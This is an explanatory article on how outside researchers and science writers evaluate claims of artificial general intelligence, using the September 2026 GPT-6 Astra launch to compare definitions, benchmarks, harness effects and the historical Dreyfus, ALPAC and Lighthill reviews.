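# How outside researchers and science writers evaluate claims of artificial general intelligence

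## What an AGI claim is and who checks it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers and companies have never agreed on a more exact definition, so two people who both say "AGI" may have different systems in mind. An AGI claim is a public statement that a named system has reached AGI or is close to it. No regulator certifies such claims and no independent test settles them, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out. Outside evaluators check the claims instead. These are people or organizations that assess a system and do not work for the company that built it, though some take money from that company or depend on it for access.

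A recent case shows most of the difficulties in evaluating AGI claims. On 1 September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived.

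### The September 2026 statements

Brockman spoke at a closed briefing, so the public record of his remarks comes from reporters. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. His bluntest statement, "I think we're there," appears in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, which cites the Washington Post. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he thought people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model".

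When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, its president, Greg Brockman, did not say yes. According to a report in The New Stack, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once included one) and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had already called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In a conversation recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he agreed that the meaning of the term was still unsettled.

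The company was more careful in writing. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post, the letters "AGI" occur only inside the names of tests.

The claim is therefore a senior executive's personal opinion, hedged nearly every time it was stated. OpenAI did not announce that Astra met the definition of AGI in its charter ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work"), and it did not name a test that would qualify a system as AGI. Some of the coverage immediately attributed the executive's opinion to the company. Fried's headline attributes the "AGI era" line to OpenAI, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that "the company says" Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. An evaluator who sets out to check OpenAI's claim to have built AGI is therefore checking a statement that does not appear in the company's announcement.

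Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", adding that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. According to The Next Web, he was replying to a claim by the head of Crusoe that Abilene, Texas, where the firm built OpenAI's data centre, was "the birthplace of AGI". Huang did not define AGI in his reply. In March, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI was already here, using the term to mean an AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Fridman proposed this definition, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, credits it to Huang and observes that he did not mention it in September.

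Reports of Altman's remark differ slightly. He made it on the podcast Sources, in an episode that the podcast's *Trailer* announced for 1 September. Information Age quotes him as calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". In a longer version, he says he *had been going to* call it an irrelevant marketing term, which is a little weaker. That version appears in 凤凰网's *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (2026), a Chinese relay of a Business Insider story. Altman seems to reject the term as a threshold while still using it as praise. At a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected the model to invent new things in a way that matters and called that "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

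### Four kinds of claim

People in the industry make at least four different claims about AGI: that it exists now, that it is imminent, that it exists in part, and that a new system is on the path to it. Evidence that would support one of these claims can be irrelevant to another.

Huang's September post and Brockman's "I think we're there" are claims that AGI exists now. To support such a claim, someone has to fix a definition before testing, collect results across all the abilities it covers, compare them with those of people who did the same tasks, and then look hard for failures. The search for failures matters because "general" refers to the entire range of abilities, so a few persistent gaps can disprove the claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an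 eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets a lower bar for AGI. In an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, he treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he argues, and he and Peter Norvig of Stanford said much the same in a 2023 essay. By that standard, the claim about Astra is true, but it could have been made about three years earlier.

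Claims that AGI is imminent concern a system that nobody can test yet. Such claims are decades old. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicting in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". More recently, Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected AGI "within three to five years", and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who dislikes the term, thought "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027. Such a forecast needs a measured trend, a reason to think the trend will hold, and a date and criterion by which others can later judge it right or wrong.

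Researchers can also check the forecast indirectly, by looking at whether people with money at stake act as if they believe it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add roughly a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation). Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that rise to spending on AI infrastructure, but Astra's release added little to it. Interest rates are evidence of what investors believe, and investors can be wrong about a model's abilities.

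Some people claim that AGI exists in part. On Nvidia's earnings call in August 2026, Huang dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The consultancy Forrester was more systematic in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its analysts scored Astra against their own staged scheme and found it just over the threshold on two of three criteria. A partial claim needs a list of the parts, written before the results come in, and a separate result for each part, including the missing ones. Without the list, "AGI for certain tasks" is hard to tell apart from ordinary narrow software, such as a calculator.

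*'It's missing something'* (Milmo and Kerr, 2025) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it called the model a "significant step on the path to artificial general intelligence". Claims of this kind commit the speaker to the least and are the hardest to refute, since almost any improvement can count as a step. Supporting one would take both a better result on some measure and an argument that more of the same improvement leads to AGI. Companies usually supply only the result, and the argument is disputed. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power on simple queries. If he is right, higher scores from ever larger training runs could be progress toward something other than AGI.

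Speakers and reporters easily switch between these claims. Musser, for example, summarizes OpenAI as saying that AGI "may have arrived or become imminent", but an evaluator would have to check those two claims in completely different ways.

### The vocabulary of testing

A *model* is the trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns input such as text or images into output such as text or mouse clicks. Astra is a model that people use through a product, ChatGPT.

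A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare systems with each other or with humans. The most important one in the Astra case is from the ARC-AGI series, which the computer scientist François Chollet began in 2019. In the original version, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the system sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and must work out the pattern and produce the next grid. The current version, ARC-AGI-3, places the system in unfamiliar games. David Rein of the evaluation nonprofit METR told Science News that the benchmark results companies report are reasonable for comparing models but "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world".

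Every test runs the model in a *harness*, the software that sets its tools and its memory between steps and manages its text. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's harness and 62.7% in the standard harness of the foundation that runs the test, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", and said the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

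Benchmark makers often keep some questions, called a *held-out test set*, from the developer and the public so that a system cannot have trained on them. This guards against contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, which raises a system's score without improving its ability. Science News gives an example involving o3, an earlier OpenAI model that did well on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the benchmark's creation and had access to its data while developing o3.

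A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer tells them apart. Brockman posted on launch day that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated." That was true in OpenAI's harness, but in the foundation's harness more than a third of the points were still unearned. Even a saturated benchmark doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond what the test can measure, or how much else the test never covered.

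### Who checks, and what they can get at

Most outside evaluators use a model as a paying customer would, through the finished product or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. A few get access before release. Hardly any can see the numbers inside a leading commercial model or its training data, which is one reason they have trouble ruling out contamination.

Benchmark nonprofits design tests and run models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains ARC-AGI, published its Astra scores on launch day, so it must have had the model before the public did. OpenAI's launch post also quoted praise from the foundation's Greg Kamradt. Early access lets an evaluator publish quickly, but it is also a benefit the evaluator could lose. The foundation called Astra "meaningful progress" but still said "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

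Academic researchers usually work with the public version of a model, after release and on their own budgets, and need nobody's consent to publish. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, assessed the Astra claim for Information Age four days after launch, while OpenAI was still widening access. She relied on the public evidence and concluded that nobody could use it to establish AGI, because there was no stable definition to measure against. Walsh's bet about the eight-year-old was a prediction of what testing would show. Neither Johnson nor Walsh was reporting their own tests, which matters when weighing expert comment from launch week.

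Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, often get a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards off. They mostly look for dangerous abilities, in hacking or biology for example, and it is not their job to decide whether something is AGI. Their access can depend on the developer's goodwill. Brockman told reporters that the US government had asked for no changes to Astra, but a clean review of this kind is not an endorsement of the AGI claim. Constantin explains that the American review is voluntary and expressly disclaims any power to approve models before release, while the European Commission's own evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market.

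Artificial Analysis, a commercial testing firm, runs models from many companies through the same tests and publishes a combined index. Such firms can do most of their work through the ordinary API, and their strength is that they treat every model similarly. OpenAI's own launch table shows Astra below three models from its rival Anthropic on this index, so anyone who took "AGI era" to mean that Astra leads at everything was mistaken.

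Science writers get briefings, launch materials and sources willing to talk to them. Franzen had OpenAI's materials in advance and reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 98.6%, but the published post gives 99.9%, so advance numbers need checking against the published version on launch day. Musser's article covers what "AGI" has meant to different researchers. He also spoke to Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, who had used the model. Goertzel said that Astra did nothing he could not do on his own, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. One expert's impression is weak evidence about a system's limits, but his is based on use, unlike much launch-week commentary.

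### Dreyfus, ALPAC and Lighthill

Outsiders were assessing AI long before leaderboards existed. People still cite three reports from the 1960s and 1970s in arguments about exaggerated claims.

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked largely for the Air Force, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to review AI research, including some by RAND's own people. His paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, was published in December 1965. Dreyfus found that research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had succeeded quickly on simple cases and then stalled. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dreyfus pointed out that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He argued that research had stalled because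 people rely on a vague awareness of the whole situation and a tolerance for ambiguity, which digital computers following rules could not reproduce. He concluded that real progress would have to wait for a different kind of machine.

Dreyfus's paper infuriated AI researchers. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, and in 1967 a chess program from the same university beat Dreyfus. He expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. His criticism of the programs he examined has held up rather well, and no computer had become world chess champion by Simon's deadline. But he wrongly assumed that the limits of one method applied to all of them. An IBM computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and digital computers now recognise patterns and handle ambiguity.

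The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964, under John Pierce of Bell Labs. Three American agencies, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, were paying for research on machine translation and wanted to know whether to continue. The committee's report, *Language and Machines*, was published in 1966. It found no shortage of translators, and it examined what machine translation cost once a person had corrected the output. One committee member, the psychologist John Carroll, had raters score human and machine translations of Russian scientific passages for how intelligible they were and how faithful to the original, and the machine translations scored worse. The committee also invited readers to compare the output of a famous 1954 demonstration, which used simple, selected sentences and read better,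 with what systems produced from ordinary scientific text ten years later.

The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation, and recommended spending on linguistics and on aids for human translators instead. American funding for machine translation largely stopped for more than a decade. The committee's judgement of the 1966 systems looks fair, and its method (a human baseline, realistic material, the full cost) is close to what a good evaluator would do now. But its scope was too narrow, because it considered mainly the needs of American agencies reading Russian and said little about people who would never hire a translator. Such people now use machine translation every day.

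Britain's Science Research Council had a similar problem in the early 1970s, as it received a growing number of grant applications in AI. It deliberately chose someone outside the field, the Cambridge applied mathematician James Lighthill, and in 1973 published his *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* with replies from researchers. Lighthill divided the work into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and a bridge between them, which was mostly building robots. He found some merit in the automation and the brain research, though less than their champions had promised, and very little in the bridge. His main technical argument was that programs face a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method that works on a toy version fails on the real one.

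The council cut its support, and for about ten years AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities. John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, objected that Lighthill's categories left out its subject, the study of intelligent problem solving in its own right. Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion limited the methods of the day, but his low opinion of work towards general-purpose machines now looks mistaken.

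Dreyfus, Pierce's committee and Lighthill all had better support for their descriptions of the systems of their day than for their predictions of what would come after. Evaluators can apply this lesson by tying each verdict to a named system and a date.

### The steps of an evaluation

Outside evaluators now divide the work among themselves, and hardly anyone carries out every step. In order, the steps are:

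1. State the claim, with its definition of AGI, in a form that a test could contradict.
2. Choose a test that measures general ability.
3. Rerun the test and see whether the reported score comes out again, and in which harness.
4. Check the questions and the answer key for errors and contamination.
5. Look for failures that the benchmark does not show.
6. Judge discoveries and long or paid work, where there may be no answer key.
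7. Find out who funds whom and who gains if people believe the claim.
8. Publish a verdict, and deal with how people receive it.
9. Say which questions the evidence leaves open.

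## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can show that "this is AGI" is false until someone specifies the system, the tasks, the people it is compared with, the test conditions and the passing score. A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that Huang and Brockman had given no definition, test or threshold. The evaluator therefore has to supply the missing details.

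### From slogan to statement

Evaluators can easily credit the wrong system. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. The formalizing and checking are therefore the only evidence here about Astra, although the discovery is evidence about what OpenAI can build.

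Naming the model isn't enough either, because the harness, the software built around the model, also affects the result. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, since companies often don't disclose the parts and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that this makes a model seem more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Testing the model alone or the whole system is defensible, as long as the claim states which was tested.

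In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) writes that "better than a human" leaves three more things unspecified: which humans, at which tasks, and with what access and effort. The median adult and the specialist are very different standards. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing the machine with a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools.

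With their proposal, a testable version of the September claim might read:

> GPT-6 Astra, as sold on 10 September 2026 and with its built-in tools, scores above the median of a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education in each of ten named faculties, on tasks it has not seen before, under the same conditions as those adults.

The ten faculties in the DeepMind paper are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A result clearly below the median on any one of them would refute the statement. Burnell and colleagues don't say that a system above the median on all ten is AGI, so an evaluator who draws that conclusion has to defend it. They also found large gaps in the existing benchmarks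 for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so someone who adopted this wording in September could not have checked all of it.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a different test in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). A judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls with feedback. The judge gives the work to a computer or to a skilled professional, each with a browser and video-calling software, and the computer passes if it does the job as well as the professional would. Ng leaves the choice of job to the judge so that developers can't tune a system to it in advance. But he doesn't say how many jobs a system has to pass, and passing on one job would be weak evidence of generality.

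### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, a Chinese commentary on the Astra launch, separates this into three conditions: the systems must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it with a high degree of autonomy. The conditions do not include consciousness or humanlike thinking.

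Each condition has loose ends. "Most" could refer to occupations, working hours or wages. The charter also sets no standard for quality, supervision, cost or time, as Aguilera Briones points out. He rated several definitions on whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test, whether breadth is built in, whether the definition takes a clear position on autonomy, whether it names a comparison group, and whether the threshold stays put over time. The charter got a middling mark on all five. (The ratings are one person's, and he says that others need to repeat them.)

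The charter's definition measures something much of the public cares about, which is what happens to work. But a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the same objection to another commercial definition, which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered, of AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. The paper points out that the iPhone generates billions without being generally intelligent.

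**Levels of AGI.** In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading systems on two scales, performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, set out the thresholds. An "Emerging" system performs about as well as an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as Virtuoso Narrow AI, and the chatbots of around 2024 reached only Emerging AGI. "Competent AGI", which requires matching the median skilled adult on most tasks, is closest to what people have usually meant by AGI.

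The definition by Morris and colleagues separates performance from generality, which arguments in the week of a launch tend to confuse. A spectacular result in mathematics raises a system's performance but doesn't make it more general. Morris and colleagues described what a suitable set of benchmarks would require, but did not supply one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme because it treats generality as all or nothing. They instead grade generality on five levels, by how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

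In "A Definition of AGI", Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its abilities. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides intelligence into broad abilities based on over a century of human test results. They chose ten abilities, weighted each at 10%, and adapted tasks from human test batteries. A total score of 100% signifies AGI.

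| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

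The breakdown is more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored thirty points higher than GPT-4, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a kind of amnesia, and warn that developers can hide it by feeding a model huge amounts of text each time they use it, so that its working memory substitutes for long-term memory.

The equal weights are a convention, and changing them changes the total. If long-term memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine weights shrank equally to make room, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, that comparison would make the overall score the lowest of the ten, which is zero for GPT-5. The researchers acknowledge that other weightings are reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.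 The examples are specific to English, and the definition leaves out physical skills.

**Skill-acquisition efficiency.** In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. By this definition, a program that needed millions of practice games to play chess superbly may still show little intelligence. His ARC-AGI tests apply the definition using unfamiliar puzzles, and the current version counts how many actions a player uses.

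It is hard for a system to meet Chollet's definition by memorizing. Critics usually object that the tests might measure only skill at one family of puzzles. Defenders reply that the puzzles are diverse and easy for people, so failing them shows a real gap in a system's abilities. The definition is also of limited use for testing claims of AGI because Chollet doesn't specify how efficient a system must be to qualify.

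**Ten tasks.** Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that success on eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
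- do much the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two need an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description

The last four are at the limit of what anybody can do:

- write books that could win a Pulitzer
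- write screenplays that could win an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify

The terms also rule out using ten unrelated systems, but they allow some tailoring to each task, using perhaps a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel that both men accept will have wide discretion in deciding the outcome. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

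A system that could do everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete six tasks, two short of the pass mark. The other two would have to come from the four hardest tasks, so even if it could formalize proofs, it would also need to produce a prizewinning book, screenplay or discovery.

### The case that AGI is already here

In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that existing language models already qualify. Their argument, which Johnson summarized for the university, goes roughly like this:

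1. General intelligence is a matter of breadth and depth. It takes ability in many domains, such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and strong performance within them.
2. Individual people have general intelligence. Nothing that individual people lack can therefore be a requirement, and that rules out perfect reliability, mastery of every subject and superhuman ability.
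3. Some things that people do have are also inessential. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, so intelligence doesn't depend on a body that moves, and the human brain is only one possible design.
4. We credit other people with intelligence on accumulating evidence, without one decisive test, and should treat machines the same way. The evidence comes in tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation; the next is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields; the highest is revolutionary discovery.
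5. Leading language models meet the first two tiers, and few people meet the third.

So if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. For the first tier, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment by other researchers at the university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human. Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that language models make things up by saying that people have false memories and cognitive biases, and nobody concludes from this that people lack intelligence.

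Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had reached the same conclusion in 2023 with a shorter argument, that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that predicting the next word is an unusual kind of narrow task, because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains access to everything else. People can lose their language to brain damage and still play chess or compose music, but he argues that language models have no clean division between language and reasoning.

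The second premise makes Chen and colleagues' argument hard to dismiss, because many popular objections to machine intelligence would also disqualify ordinary people. But the same premise can be used against them. Nearly everyone can learn something and build on it days later, and GPT-5 scored zero on that kind of memory. They could reply that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent, so lasting memory, like Hawking's voice, is not essential to intelligence. Benchmark scores can't settle whether intelligence requires lasting memory, which is probably the most important disagreement in the debate.

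### The reply

Marcus and two colleagues published a short response in *Nature* and a longer one online. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reason as follows:

1. Researchers introduced the term AGI for systems with robust and flexible competence, including in situations that are new to them.
2. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers can train for them. Success on benchmarks, even many of them, doesn't establish that kind of competence.
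3. Matching behaviour doesn't establish it either, because very different processes can produce the same output. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could do it with new photographs, but nobody credits them with flexible reasoning on that account.
4. Outside the tests, the systems are brittle. They lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and rely on people to set problems up and correct mistakes.

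They conclude that Chen and colleagues have mistaken an increasingly good approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. Their best evidence for the third premise is an experiment on judging news sources. Language models often reached the same verdicts as people, but they gave confident answers when the evidence was thin or conflicting and people held back. Comparing only the verdicts would miss this difference, which would matter to anyone who relied on the model's confidence.

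The third premise can lead to a dispute about facts or about what deserves the name "intelligence". If a different process leads to different failures, an evaluator can look for them and settle the matter with evidence. But someone may object to the process even when no failure ever follows, and that objection concerns the definition of intelligence. Most people who write definitions avoid this second question. Burnell and colleagues, for example, look only at what a system can do and stay neutral about how it does it.

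The fourth premise is dated, because the reply was written before Astra. The reply played down AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because some of those problems had stayed open through obscurity. That objection doesn't apply to Navier–Stokes, which is well known. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But slow adoption can cause slow economic gains, so they are weak evidence about what a system can do.

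### Who moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing the definition to suit its conclusion.

Critics of AGI claims have long been accused of changing the standard once machines meet it. Musser recounts that when programs mastered chess, then Go, then conversation, the field redrew the line between people and machines each time to keep them apart. Forrester's analysts now make a similar charge against Marcus. They say he helped write the definition of AGI with ten abilities, then shifted the debate to the ten tasks of his bet, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

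The word "shifted" doesn't fit the dates. Marcus and Brundage published the tasks in December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, and took them from essays Marcus had written in 2023 and 2024. The other half of the complaint is fair, because a Nobel-calibre discovery is far beyond a well-educated adult and Marcus has put his name to both standards. A system could score 100% on one and fail the other, so he should say which one defines AGI.

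Critics also have a reasonable case for abandoning the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text chat. Ng notes that in the Loebner Prize, a contest that ran the test, faking typing errors helped programs fool the judges. People knew about this weakness long before language models did well on the test.

Critics say that people who claim AGI weaken the definition until current products meet it. Ng thinks a reasonable standard is the ability to do any intellectual task a human can, and says that businesses promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify the promise with a much lower standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that some people now define AGI by benchmark scores and others by economic output, and that both groups have dropped the original requirement of flexibility. Huang's statements fit this criticism, since he used a billion-dollar business as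 the criterion in March and gave no criterion in September.

Artificial general intelligence never had a single agreed definition. Burnell and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence, which is close to OpenAI's work-based definition. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Goertzel. The book's definition required some self-understanding and autonomous self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. Chen and colleagues drop the self-control because they hold that autonomy adds nothing to intelligence, so their standard is lower than the book's. Whether it is also lower than Gubrud's is harder to say.

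Evaluators can change a standard without cheating. Aguilera Briones suggests checking whether the new threshold applies only to future results, leaves a public record, and keeps the old results readable. When the ARC-AGI organizers replaced a test that systems had begun to beat, they announced the new version in advance and explained why. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, which is a drawback, but results already earned on the old version still stand.

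### Astra under each definition

AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, from Turing's imitation game to Chollet's puzzles, and found that none of them is generally accepted. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks whether a system can create something its designers cannot explain, it cites only "prior GPT evidence", which refers to earlier models. It also notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

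The table applies that evidence to the definitions above. "Not tested" means that nobody had produced the kind of result the definition requires, and it doesn't imply "not met".

| Definition and threshold | Evidence on Astra, September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter: better than humans at most valuable work | Scores on office and professional tasks, but no comparison across most paid work | Not tested |
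| Levels of AGI: "Emerging" | Earlier chatbots had already qualified | Met |
| Levels of AGI: "Competent" | No percentiles against skilled adults across most tasks | Not tested |
| Ten abilities: 100% | The original paper scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Not tested; probably not met |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency: no threshold for AGI | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Strong result on these games; not tested beyond them |
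| Marcus–Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No ruling from the judges | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues: first two tiers | Earlier models had qualified, by their account | Met |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended language ability | The models of 2023 had qualified, by their account | Met |

The charter row stayed open for some time. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% …* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional work. OpenAI did report 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 describes as close to real office processes, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of difficult professional tasks. The 41.4% is the share of the test at which Astra succeeded. Without a human baseline, it doesn't show whether a typical worker would do better or worse, though both scores seem low for a system that outperforms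 people at most work.

The verdict of "probably not met" for the ten abilities is inferred from a report about Astra's memory. Forrester's analysts, who view Astra favorably, say that what it learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 disappeared at the end of the run. If the public product has the same limitation, Astra would lose points for long-term memory storage and couldn't reach 100%. Confirming this would still require running the tests.

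The best new evidence concerns Chollet's definition. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that counting a player's actions, unlike recording only wins, shows how much experience of a game the player needed. Astra usually needed less than the human baseline.

On launch day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He was reporting that nobody had demonstrated a pass, and the evidence relevant to some of the tasks was already changing. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the task about new video games, and Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof to the one about formalizing mathematics. Neither would satisfy the terms as written. The mathematics task, for instance, requires success on all of 20 papers from different fields. The bet also covers AI systems in general, so the judges could count the internal model's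 discovery towards the Nobel-calibre task, although it doesn't count towards a claim about Astra.

### How much of this is about words

One way to find out what two people disagree about is to ask each of them to predict, without using the term "AGI", what Astra will do on a stated task. Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably make similar predictions. Bach complains that the models need too much data and computing power, and Agüera y Arcas need not deny this, so they differ over whether efficiency belongs in the definition. Marcus and Chen would disagree about the predictions themselves. Marcus predicted on launch day that Astra would have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks", and called the robustness of its new abilities the key question, which testing can help answer.

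Aguilera Briones isolated the part of the disagreement that comes from definitions. He took the claim that the systems of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition. The systems could qualify under a definition based on task performance if the tasks were chosen favourably. They did not qualify under the ten abilities or Chollet's definition, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence about jobs. Because the systems and their scores were the same throughout, the differences in the results came entirely from the definitions.

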